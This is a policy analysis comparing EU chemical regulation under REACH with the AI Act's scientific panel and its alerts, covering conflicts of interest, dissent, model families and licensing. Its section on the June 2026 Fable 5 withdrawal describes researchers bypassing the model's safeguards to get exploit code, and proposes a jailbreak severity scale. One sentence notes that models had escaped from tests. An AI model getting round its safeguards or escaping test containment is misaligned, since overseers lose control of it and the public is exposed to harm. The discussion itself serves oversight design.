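Conflict-of-interest rules mainly address pressure on members. A disclosure form can show that an expert owns shares in an AI company, but not that the expert's close colleagues all see AI risk the same way.

Companies can also influence the law before a regulator starts work. *Working the System*, a 2010 study of tobacco lobbying, describes how the chemical industry hired consultants to assess the costs of REACH while the EU was still drafting it. The assessments greatly exaggerated those costs, and the industry weakened a planned requirement to replace some of the most hazardous chemicals.

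### Governments and their chemical industries

Each EU government appoints one member of the Member State Committee, and REACH does not treat these members as independent scientists. Article 85 bars governments from giving improper instructions to members of ECHA's two scientific committees, but this rule does not cover the Member State Committee. A government can therefore tell its appointee to oppose listing a substance that a local factory makes.

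Under Article 88, committee members must declare their interests in writing every year and again at each meeting. Anyone who declares an interest in an item may not vote on it. This would bar an official who owned shares in a company that makes solvents from voting on those solvents. It would probably not bar an official whose minister wanted to protect a factory that makes them, because that official would have no personal interest to declare.

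Policy concerns enter the committee's votes. When Austria abstained on melamine, it was worried about the consequences of listing it, although the vote was only about the hazard. This does not prove that industry pressured Austria, since a government can sincerely think a measure unsuitable.

Open disagreement in the committee is rare. *Economic interests cloud hazard reductions in the European regulation of substances* (Coria, Kristiansson and Gustavsson, 2022) reports that by February 2020, only about 4% of dossiers had ended without full agreement. In about another 6%, governments had withdrawn the dossier or failed to get the substance identified. Governments may file only strong cases. They may also avoid substances that other governments would defend, and these figures don't include dossiers that were never written.

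Dependence on industry data is harder to avoid, because ECHA checks only some of the companies' registration files for compliance and there is little published research on many chemicals. Companies also have an advantage in public consultations. Coria and colleagues cite earlier studies in which business was much better represented than environmental and consumer groups.

### Do economic interests affect which chemicals are listed?

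Coria and colleagues tested this by comparing the 303 chemicals on the Candidate List in February 2020 with three other groups: all 22,425 chemicals registered under REACH, the 999 on ChemSec's SIN List, and 1,938 that the Swedish government's PRIO tool marks for phasing out. For each chemical they collected:

- a hazard score for cancer, genetic damage and harm to reproduction, based on the share of companies that label the chemical with those hazards
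- a similar score for harm to aquatic life
- the amount made in or imported into the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), and the number of countries involved
- a rank for how often it appeared in 36 toxicology journals between 2000 and 2019

They then used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome when the others stay the same. (A chemical with a 20% chance of listing has odds of 1 to 4.) Compared with all registered chemicals, the highest possible hazard score multiplied the odds of listing by 184, while a lack of published research divided the odds by 46. The number of countries that made or imported a chemical had the largest effect. The odds were 520 times lower if every country in the area did so than if none did.

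The figure of 520 compares two extremes. The model uses the square root of the number of countries, so the first few matter most. If the scale runs to 30 countries, the estimate implies that *n* countries change the odds by this factor:

520^(−√(n ÷ 30))

One country would cut the odds to about a third, and four countries to about a tenth. These are still large effects.

The choice of comparison group probably inflates them, however. A registered chemical has at least one company behind it and so at least one country, whereas 144 of the 303 listed chemicals had none. In such data, a chemical with no countries is almost certain to be a listed one, whatever role politics played. The other two lists include unregistered chemicals, which makes them a fairer comparison, and they do not show the same pattern:

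| Candidate List compared with | Amount made or imported | Number of countries |
|---|---|---|
| All registered chemicals | Higher | Lower |
| SIN List | Lower | Higher |
| PRIO phase-out list | Higher | No significant difference |

The lower amounts in the SIN comparison are the best sign of economic influence, because ChemSec judges its chemicals by the same legal criteria without having to persuade governments. But ChemSec wants companies to stop using the chemicals it names, so it has a reason to favour widely used ones.

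Coria and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why governments chose the 144 chemicals that nobody had registered. Governments may pick hazardous chemicals whose listing would upset no one. A more favourable explanation is that they list unused chemicals to stop companies from adopting them as substitutes. Germany and Sweden, which have long supported strict rules, proposed many of the 144.

Group entries may also have contributed. The Candidate List had only 224 entries two years later, so the 303 chemicals must include individual members of groups, some of which may never have been sold. The last registration deadline for chemicals already on the market was in 2018, so some companies may have dropped a chemical because of its listing before they had to register it, which would mean the listing had worked.

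Coria and colleagues say that their model cannot establish causes. They could not separate production from imports or observe the political negotiations, and they did not study restrictions, which governments can use for the same chemicals. The study therefore does not prove capture, but it shows that almost half of the listed chemicals had no registered European producer or importer, a poor result for a procedure meant to get dangerous chemicals off the market.

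### Who sits on the AI panel

In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025), an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, reports that hundreds of people applied for the panel's 60 seats. He also reports that national governments pressed for national quotas, using their power to approve the panel's rules. The Commission must appoint between one and three nationals of each country in the European Economic Area, if qualified people apply and the panel still covers the necessary expertise. At least 48 of the 60 members must come from these countries.

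The European Commission's list names 49 members. All 27 EU countries, Norway and Iceland have at least one. The other 11 come from elsewhere, including the United States, China and Canada.

Since no country can have more than 5% of the votes, one government would struggle to capture the panel through its nationals. But the quotas shrink the pool of candidates. Zenner doubted that very small countries such as Malta and Cyprus would each have someone ready for the job, and wanted the Commission to use the exception for expertise. Nationality is also only a rough guide to loyalty, since a Swedish expert, for example, may work in California.

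### What members must declare

The European Commission's implementing regulation bars panel members from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one during their term, "which could affect their independence", a qualification that leaves some room for judgement. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) quotes a stricter clause from an earlier draft, under which experts "shall not have financial or other interests" in a provider. The final text has no such ban, so owning shares in an AI company does not automatically disqualify an expert.

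Members of the scientific panel must declare their interests. The form in the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) asks about the past five years of employment, consultancy, unpaid posts, advisory roles and research funding. It also asks about patents, expert testimony, positions the applicant has publicly defended and the interests of close family. Applicants must report any investment of more than €10,000 in one company with an interest in the field.

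The form is extensive, but some of the answers will not be very informative. The question on research funding covers the applicant's institution as well as the applicant, so if a developer gives a grant to one laboratory at a university, colleagues who received none of the money may have to answer yes. An applicant with €9,000 in each of five AI companies could still answer no to the question about investments.

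A larger gap is that the ban covers a member's own contract with a provider but does not mention contracts held by the member's employer. A company that tests models for developers could lose business if one of its employees supported an alert about a client. The ban also ends with the member's term, and the regulation has no waiting period before a former member can take a job with a developer.

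A declared interest is not necessarily a conflict. Officials review each declaration and can appoint the expert without conditions, refuse the appointment, or exclude the expert from certain meetings and votes. Under REACH, a committee member who declares an interest in an item is automatically barred from voting on it.

Excluding members with ties to a developer from a vote could make it harder to issue an alert about that developer, because an alert needs a majority of all members, including those excluded. If ten of the 60 members were excluded, 31 of the other 50, or 62%, would have to vote in favour. It would then be harder to issue an alert about a company that funded many AI researchers, even if everyone followed the rules.

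The European Commission has published the members' biographies and declarations in one PDF. It asks search engines not to show the declarations, which may protect relatives named in them but makes the declarations harder to find. The panel's rules of procedure must also be public, but the Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November 2026, did not mention any. Outsiders therefore could not use the page to check how the panel would count silent or excluded members. The Advisory Forum adopted its rules on 16 November, according to Uuk.

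### What the Commission controls

Members may not take instructions from anyone, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary of Article 68. But the Commission chooses the members and decides after two years whether to renew their terms, so a member who wants to stay has some reason not to annoy its officials.

The Commission can also dismiss members who lose their independence or break confidentiality, under the implementing regulation. The call for applications adds another ground, which is being "no longer capable of contributing effectively". Neither text provides for a hearing or an appeal. The extra ground may only be meant for members who stop attending, but the Commission decides what counts as an effective contribution.

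The Commission appoints the chair and vice-chair after the panel recommends them by majority vote. In 2026 the members nominated Ó hÉigeartaigh and Moës, who now hold the posts. The chair's independence matters because the Commission consults the chair when assigning tasks, and because the chair decides whether to ask for a hearing.

The AI Office receives alerts and also helps run the secretariat, which identifies and manages conflicts of interest. Its officials therefore help decide which scientists are fit to work on the alerts. They also strongly influence the agenda. At the November meeting, the AI Office presented the priorities it wanted scientific help with, according to the European Commission.

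The AI Office may have hired a member of the expert panel. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a reposted Commission announcement, reports that the Office has appointed Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford to a lead scientific post. The panel's list of members also includes an Alessandro Abate. If they are the same person, one of the scientists meant to warn the Office also works for it. The panel's rules require members to be independent of AI providers but contain no similar requirement for the AI Office.

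Pay is the clearest weakness, because members who prepare an alert on their own initiative work for free. A salaried professor might manage this, but a self-employed researcher would lose income. An organisation that campaigns on AI risk might let an employee write an alert during working hours. The pay rules could therefore leave the panel's main power to the members whose employers care most about the result.

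Officials may also have reasons unrelated to science for wanting fewer alerts. According to Uuk, the EU is renewing its push for a global agreement on AI and hopes the United States will become more willing to join. An alert about an American model could complicate that effort. There is no evidence that officials have pressed the panel to issue fewer alerts, and they added its questions to their requests to OpenAI and Anthropic.

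### Could companies tame the panel?

Before the Commission wrote the panel's rules, ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) argued that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. It quoted David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, who argued that conflicts of interest have to be eliminated because nobody can manage them. ICCL later proposed that any conflict should disqualify a candidate.

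ICCL also gave a legal reason for caution. It warned that companies could overturn decisions against them if the panel was not objectively impartial, as had happened in a medicines case in March 2024.

Leading AI researchers often have ties to industry through research grants, policy work or contracts to test models for weaknesses. Zenner thinks these ties need not be a problem if enough panel members have none and the panel is impartial as a group.

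The disagreement partly depends on how many experts have no ties to developers. ICCL thought the Commission would easily find enough, because European governments fund excellent researchers. But its letter also quotes an American competition official who found it "increasingly rare to encounter a truly neutral academic expert". Hundreds of applicants would make a strict rule easier to apply, but Zenner does not report how many had no ties.

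A total ban on ties to developers would exclude many of the people who know closed models best, because outsiders usually need a developer's permission to test them before release. A small grant from four years ago is not a good enough reason to lose that knowledge. Current ties are more serious, especially if a member's employer earns much of its income from one developer. The Commission could exclude such a member from work on that developer's models but let them work on others.

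### Could the panel warn too often?

People who think AI could cause a catastrophe are more likely to make a career of studying that risk. The call for applications favoured such careers, because applicants needed expertise in at least one of eight areas, six of which were about risks or ways to reduce them. The other two were evaluating models and measuring compute. Specialists in discrimination and fundamental rights could also qualify, so the call did not favour only people worried about catastrophe.

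Some members also share institutions. Ten are affiliated with ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers (ELLIS, 2026). According to the University of Cambridge, the panel includes three current and two former members of its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, one of whom chairs the panel. Five people from the same centre probably bring less varied views than five who have never worked together, although colleagues can still disagree.

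Another member, Mantas Mazeika, works for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, and his work includes research on catastrophic AI risks. CAIS wrote that the panel's mandate "sits squarely within" its own aim of turning safety research into rules for powerful AI. If a trade association had written the same about one of its employees, critics would have asked about independence. It is fair to ask here too, although the statement does not mean that Mazeika would support a weak alert.

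The ban on contracts applies only to AI providers. A researcher may take money from a foundation that wants strict AI laws, although the declaration form covers support from non-profit bodies with an interest in the field. Treating developers and foundations differently is defensible, because a panel warning about a developer's model can directly cost the developer money, while a foundation usually has no such exposure. Still, a strong belief can bias a scientist as much as a grant can, and the bias does not go away when the scientist declares the belief.

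Members who vote together because they share an outlook can affect the result far more than one member with a conflict of interest, and can produce too many warnings or too few. If each of the 60 members has an independent 40% chance of supporting an alert, it will very probably fail. If 20 members are certain to support it and the other 40 each keep their 40% chance, the alert needs 11 more votes and its chance of passing rises to about 96%. If the 20 are certain to oppose it, the alert has almost no chance of passing.

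Too many warnings would do limited harm because an alert has no legal force, although officials could start to ignore the panel. Missed warnings may be worse. Coria and colleagues cite earlier research on chemicals, which found that policymakers failed to regulate something harmful more often than they acted too cautiously.

Under the current rules, too few warnings are the more likely problem, because the experts are unpaid, an alert needs a majority of all members, and the AI Office can close alerts without explanation. The panel had announced no alert by early December, even after models had escaped from tests. This is weak evidence either way, since the AI Office was already questioning the companies.

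### Possible remedies

Publishing alerts would help with both worries. Scientists would have more reason to reject a weak case if they knew that other specialists would read their reasoning, and officials would find it harder to suppress a well-supported alert. The Commission could publish each alert after the AI Office had made its decision, with sensitive details removed. A mistaken alert would still do the company some damage, so the Commission should publish the company's reply with it.

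The AI Office should also explain why it closes an alert, as it already must when it refuses a national authority's request for the panel's help. In 2024 ICCL asked for deadlines on the panel's requests and for decisions to be published with reasons. The final regulation sets the deadlines but does not require the Office to publish its decisions.

Paid time would cost little compared with the evaluations that an alert might prompt. The Commission could give the panel a yearly budget of perhaps 200 working days for investigations that the panel starts itself. If an investigation took a rapporteur ten days and two contributors five days each, the budget would cover ten investigations. The panel should pay for the time whether or not an alert follows, so that nobody earns more by finding a danger. The members would have to choose the subjects themselves, because otherwise the AI Office would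 have another way to control the panel's agenda.

Minority opinions would show officials how much the scientists disagree. Dissenting members of the Member State Committee already give their reasons in writing. If the AI panel did the same, the AI Office could tell an alert with 58 supporters from one with 31. The panel could also let 20 members publish a note of concern when they cannot get a majority. The note would have to make clear that most members had not supported it, because a newspaper might otherwise treat it as an alert.

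The panel may be able to introduce written dissents itself, with the secretariat's agreement, because the regulation lets it add "more specific procedures" for alerts to its rules of procedure. The Commission would probably have to amend the regulation either to exclude conflicted members from the total when counting a majority or to pay for members' own initiatives.

A single four-year term would also make members more independent, because they would not need the Commission to reappoint them. But AI changes quickly, and an expert chosen in 2026 may know much less about the leading models of 2030. The Commission could replace a quarter of the members each year to keep the panel's knowledge current, and dismiss members early only for published reasons.

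## Which parts of the chemical procedure would work for AI

REACH's duty on companies to supply data would help AI oversight more than any other feature the EU could copy from it, and listing by default would help least. A public registry of intentions, a standard dossier and open comments could all work, but only if the EU adapted them.

### A registry of intentions

Governments announce planned chemical proposals in ECHA's public registry. The European Commission's *Rolling List of (groups of) substances for restriction* (2024) has a separate category for restrictions already announced there, which helps officials avoid preparing the same proposal twice.

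The AI panel could use something similar. Two members in different countries might otherwise spend weeks testing the same model, and an outside evaluator with unpublished results would not know that anyone wanted them.

But a public notice would also warn the developer. A chemical company that learns of a proposal cannot change the molecule and can do little except gather evidence. An AI developer planning an open release could publish the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) early, before any new duties applied. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of a model once its weights are public. Criminals might also learn from a notice which model to try.

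A confidential registry, open to panel members and the AI Office, would keep most of the benefit. The Commission could publish the number of alerts in preparation twice a year without naming any models.

### A standard dossier

The AI Office's two-week period begins only when an alert is "complete". A form agreed in advance would define "complete". It could have fields for the exact version of the model, who tested it, how many times, which safeguards were in place, and how older models did on the same task.

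Part of such a form already exists in draft. After a dispute with the US government in June 2026, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for "jailbreaks", which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
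- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

The panel would have to adapt this scale, because companies wrote it to judge their own products and it covers only failures of safeguards.

Officials may keep adding to a standard form. If an alert took as much work as an Annex XV dossier, unpaid scientists would write very few. The form should be short and accept "unknown" as an answer, especially for facts that only the developer has.

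### Open comments

Comments on chemicals come from groups that want stricter rules as well as from companies that want weaker ones. When Germany proposed restricting bisphenol A and similar substances, the European Environmental Bureau, a federation of campaign groups, asked for the restriction to be widened to cover all bisphenols known or suspected to disrupt hormones in the environment (EEB, 2023).

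Researchers outside the AI panel have no official way to send it evidence, so they would gain most from a right to comment. However, the 45-day comment period for chemicals is more than three times as long as the AI Office's two-week deadline. A developer could also ask its users to send objections, and a language model could write thousands of them in an afternoon.

The panel could instead accept evidence about any model at any time, through an address the secretariat must monitor. For a particular alert, it could ask the provider and a few independent evaluators to comment in confidence within ten days. This would let outsiders contribute without delaying urgent cases.

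### Listing by default

A chemical goes onto the Candidate List if nobody sends a relevant comment, as happened with bisphenol AF. Copying this rule for AI would achieve little, because a designation affects one named company, which would nearly always object.

The exception might be a small open-source developer that missed the notice. It would then have to meet all the upper-tier duties because it had not replied, even if its model was harmless. It could also complain in court that nobody had heard its side.

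A default action would be more useful when officials don't respond to an alert. If the AI Office had neither closed an alert nor acted on it after two weeks, the rules could require the Commission to send the provider a request for information. A request takes little effort to send, and the Office could avoid it by closing the alert on time. This might require amending the AI Act itself, because Article 90 leaves the Commission free to decide whether to act.

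### A duty to supply data

Providers in the upper tier already have to test their models and report serious incidents. The panel is most likely to lack data on models just below the compute threshold, where its alerts could also make the most difference.

The EU could require a short filing for every model trained with more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the current threshold. The filing would list the model's size, training compute, number of business users, and results on a few standard tests of dangerous abilities. At the rate in the Commission's example, a training run of that size takes about 570,000 chip-hours on H100s. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the run would cost over $1.1 million, so the filing would be a small expense by comparison.

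McKernon and colleagues propose that developers check their entries in a registry of advanced models twice a year. They would also require businesses that use such a model to verify that its developer has registered it, which is close to REACH's rule of "no data, no market". An unregistered model would then lose customers even before a regulator noticed it.

Experience with REACH suggests that some filings would be poor. According to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP*, ECHA's own report lists data quality and late updates to registrations among the agency's main difficulties. AI developers would also have more freedom than chemical companies to choose flattering tests, because AI has few agreed test methods like those for toxicity. The AI Office would therefore have to choose the tests and repeat some of them itself.

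### When evidence is too dangerous to publish

ECHA can usually publish a chemical's hazard data without helping anyone cause harm. A study of nerve damage in print workers, for example, is of little use to a poisoner. But anyone who reads a prompt that makes a model write working attack code could use it, so publishing the evidence could cause the harm the alert was meant to prevent.

The panel could still make much of the evidence public. It could publish its conclusion, the kind of test and the success rate, and withhold the prompts, the attack code and the names of vulnerable systems. It could release more once the developer had fixed the problem. Anthropic did roughly this in June 2026, when it described what a jailbreak had achieved and announced that a new safeguard blocked it in over 99% of cases.

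Trade secrets are a more familiar problem. ECHA's *Assessment of regulatory needs* (2021), which covers bisphenols, lists many production volumes as "not (publicly) available" and identifies a few substances only by a placeholder number. An AI alert could likewise leave out a model's design and training data. But such omissions can hinder assessment. According to the Nordic Council of Ministers' *Analyses of case examples*, missing chemical structures make it harder to predict the hazards of one bisphenol from tests on another.

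### Replacing one bisphenol with another

An EU ban on bisphenol A in thermal paper, which is used for till receipts, took effect in January 2020. An ECHA survey then found that manufacturers had replaced it with other bisphenols, according to the Food Packaging Forum. The main replacement was bisphenol S, according to ECHA's *Group assessment identifies need to restrict more than 30 bisphenols*. ECHA later identified bisphenol S as a substance of very high concern as well, because it disrupts hormones in people and wildlife. Regulators call replacing one hazardous chemical with another "regrettable substitution".

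ECHA responded by assessing bisphenols together. Its 2021 assessment covered 148 substances with the same basic structure, two rings of carbon atoms joined by a bridge. ECHA singled out 34 of them for restriction because there was evidence or some indication that they disrupt hormones or harm reproduction. ECHA (2022) expected the 34 to change as it received more data.

A common structure was therefore a poor basis for deciding which substances to restrict, though it worked well for finding ones that might be hazardous. The Nordic Council of Ministers also criticises how ECHA defined the group. ECHA left out molecules above an arbitrary weight and excluded some flame retardants partly because of how companies use them. It then sorted the rest by the bridge between the rings, although another part of the molecule seems to matter more for hormone disruption.

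Germany's proposal, BAuA's *Annex XV Restriction Report* (2022), named bisphenol A and several close relatives, and allowed authorities to add others later. To be added, a substance would need both the right chemical structure and official recognition as a hormone disruptor in the environment. This avoids restricting harmless relatives, but a manufacturer could keep using a suspected one until officials had finished assessing it. The European Environmental Bureau therefore wanted suspected substances included from the start.

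### What counts as the same model?

A model is much easier to change than a molecule. *The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, describes a range of changes. At one end, a business writes its own prompts or connects the model to its documents. In the middle, it fine-tunes the model by training it further on new data. At the other end, it distils the model into a smaller one.

Hacker and Holweg would judge whether a change to a model is substantial by the computing power it took and by whether it creates or increases a risk. Computing power alone would be a bad test, since a little fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. They also recommend keeping the original version, so that investigators can repeat a test on it to find out whether a fault was there from the start.

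Model families are harder to define than groups of bisphenols. A laboratory can work out a chemical's structure from a sample, but an outsider may not be able to tell which model a company used to train another. A distilled model can also acquire dangerous abilities from its parent without sharing any of its weights.

Closely related models can pose different risks too. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. It would make sense for the Commission to treat them as one if it were worried about what the underlying model could do, but it would have to judge them separately if it were worried about weak safeguards.

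The German approach to bisphenols suggests a workable rule. A designation could cover a later model from the same provider if it met two conditions:

- it was built from the designated model's weights or trained on its output
- it did about as well on the test that led to the designation

The provider would have to run the test and could avoid designation by showing that the new model did much worse. This would spare a small model distilled to translate menus. A provider might be tempted to put little effort into the test, so the AI Office would need the right to repeat it.

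### A new version two months later

Suppose the panel sends an alert on 1 March because the model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold, can break into company networks. The AI Office takes two weeks to respond, and the Commission needs another three months to designate the model, so the designation comes in mid-June. But the company replaces the model with a new version on 1 May, before the designation.

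The designation's effect depends on how the company made that version. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a provider's later work on the same large training run counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. Another firm that modifies a model counts as a new provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, in this case 3 × 10^24 operations.

| How the new version was made | Covered by the designation now? | Covered by the family rule? |
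|---|---|---|
| The company fine-tuned the original | Probably | Yes, if it does about as well on the test |
| The company distilled the original into a smaller model | Probably not | Yes, if it does about as well on the test |
| The company trained a new model from scratch, still below the threshold | No | No |
| Another firm fine-tuned a downloaded copy | The original provider keeps its duties, but the other firm probably has none | No |

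Distillation would be the easiest way out. Suppose the company used the original, which has 100 billion parameters, to write 2 trillion tokens of text, and trained a model with 10 billion parameters on them:

writing the text: 2 × (1 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^23 operations

training the small model: 6 × (1 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^23 operations

The total is about 5% of the threshold. If the small model was nearly as good at hacking, the panel would have to start again. Preparing a new alert would take a month and the rest of the procedure three and a half months, so the second designation would come in mid-September. By then, a company that released a new version every two months would have released two more, even if it was not trying to avoid the rules.

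A family rule would close that gap but not the last two in the table. The rules could at least require the provider of a new model trained from scratch to run the same test and send the AI Office the result before release. Firms that fine-tune downloaded copies are harder to deal with, because there could be thousands of these firms and the Office may not know who they are.

Providers could fairly object that a family rule would make them test versions nobody had complained about, and could delay a release if the result was unclear. The Act also refers to designating "a model", so a court might require the Commission to examine each version and hear the provider on it. A right to challenge the test result within a few weeks would meet some of these objections, but the Act would probably still need amending.

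### California's scientific committees

In California, scientists can list a chemical without a politician's approval. Proposition 65, which voters adopted in 1986, requires the state to keep a list of chemicals known to cause cancer or reproductive harm. The governor appoints two committees of outside experts. If either committee finds that valid scientific tests have "clearly shown" that a chemical causes such harm, the chemical goes on the list. Chemicals can also be listed in other ways, including through findings by certain recognised scientific bodies.

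The committees do not list everything they consider. The reproductive harm committee declined to list bisphenol A in 2009, then listed it in 2015 after more research. It listed bisphenol S, the best-known substitute for bisphenol A, only eight years later, in 2023, even though it did not need anyone's permission to do so.

When California lists a chemical, businesses mainly have to warn people before exposing them to it, and they have a year to prepare. The listing does not ban the chemical. Critics complain that the warnings have become so common that shoppers ignore them, and that private lawsuits push companies to put them on products that pose little risk.

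The EU could give a majority of its AI panel a similar power, but it would have to set a higher standard of proof. "Reason to suspect" is too weak a standard to justify imposing costly duties on a company, and California's scientists have to meet a much stricter test for a milder result. EU law also limits how much discretion the Commission can delegate to another body. It would be more realistic to let the panel trigger a small measure by itself, such as a compulsory request for the developer's test results.

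### The Stockholm Convention

The Stockholm Convention is a global treaty on chemicals that persist, build up in living things and travel long distances. Any member country can propose a chemical. A review committee of 31 experts, chosen by governments, checks it against the treaty's criteria, writes a profile of its risks and then studies ways to control it. If the committee recommends a ban or a limit, the member countries decide by consensus or, if they cannot reach it, by a three-quarters vote.

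These experts have less freedom than California's, since governments choose them and can reject their advice. But they describe the danger and also recommend what to do about it. An AI alert could also include recommendations, for instance that the Commission evaluate a model or require stronger safeguards. The Commission would then find it harder to respond with a token request for documents.

The treaty also allows families of chemicals to be listed together. The EU proposed PFOA, a persistent chemical once used to make non-stick coatings, in 2015, and the member countries listed it in 2019 along with its salts and the compounds that break down into it. GenX, the replacement that Chemours later defended in court, does not break down into PFOA, so it fell outside the group. A family rule for AI would similarly miss a new model that a company trained from scratch.

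Four years from proposal to listing would be far too slow for a leading AI model.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government showed how quickly a state can act without any of these steps. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called too. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m. on 12 June.

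The Commerce Department issued an export control order that barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using the two models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it blocked access for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the department probably used a type of letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. The government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

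The two sides disagreed about almost everything else. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had provided only verbal evidence.

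Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. In one case, Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a software flaw, and all eight other models tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who saw Amazon's report through Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion.

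An independent panel could have run this comparison before the order. If it had found that a cheap older model could do the same thing, officials would have had little reason to shut down the new one. Anthropic would have had a much weaker case if only Fable 5 could do it. Amazon's warning also needed checking because the company is a major investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so outsiders could not easily tell where its interests lay.

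After two weeks, on 26 June, officials let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that the commerce secretary had decided that appropriate safeguards were in place. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added its new safeguard.

The argument for the government's approach is that it was fast. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials believed, the EU's two weeks to decide whether to look into an alert would have been much too long. The EU could add an emergency alert for such cases. Five panel members with the right expertise might have 48 hours to check the evidence, and any restriction that followed would end after 14 days unless a majority of the panel supported it. The five members would sometimes be wrong, but a mistaken restriction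 would last two weeks, less than the 18 days that Anthropic's models spent under export controls.

### Licensing every frontier model

If a regulator had to approve each leading model before release, it would not need to wait for scientists to warn of a danger. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out such a scheme, based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration approves new types of aircraft. A developer would need permission before training a model above a compute threshold. During training, the regulator would write a list of safety requirements and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. The developer could release the model only after passing all the experiments.

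The main advantage of licensing is that the company would have to show that its model is safe, whereas under the AI Act the panel or the Commission first has to find a reason for concern. The number of applicants would also be manageable, since few companies can afford to train the largest models.

*Certified Safe* acknowledges that regulators do not yet know how to write a complete list of requirements or design experiments that reliably prove a model meets them. It also acknowledges that a company could use an unapproved model internally, that a compute threshold may be a poor filter, and that the process could slow innovation. The aviation comparison also has limits, because engineers understand why a wing fails much better than anyone understands why a model misbehaves.

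Political support for some check before release is growing. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing before release and assessment by qualified outside experts (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*). The next day, Yoshua Bengio, speaking at the UN Security Council as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for licensing (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Mandatory testing is the milder demand, because a developer could still release a model that did badly unless someone had the power to stop it.

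The United States has moved towards licensing while denying it. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary system for vetting advanced models and said it did not authorise mandatory licensing, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. Ten days later the government forced Fable 5 offline. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls this the compulsory approval that the order had ruled out, with even less process than the voluntary system. In October the voluntary system's framework was still unpublished, so developers could not prepare for its approval test, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not tell which models it covered.

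A published licensing scheme would be fairer, but it would still need something like the panel's alerts. A licence based on training compute would miss the model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and the small model distilled from it. It would also do little about a danger that testers discovered six months after a model was approved, unless someone had the right to make the regulator reassess it.
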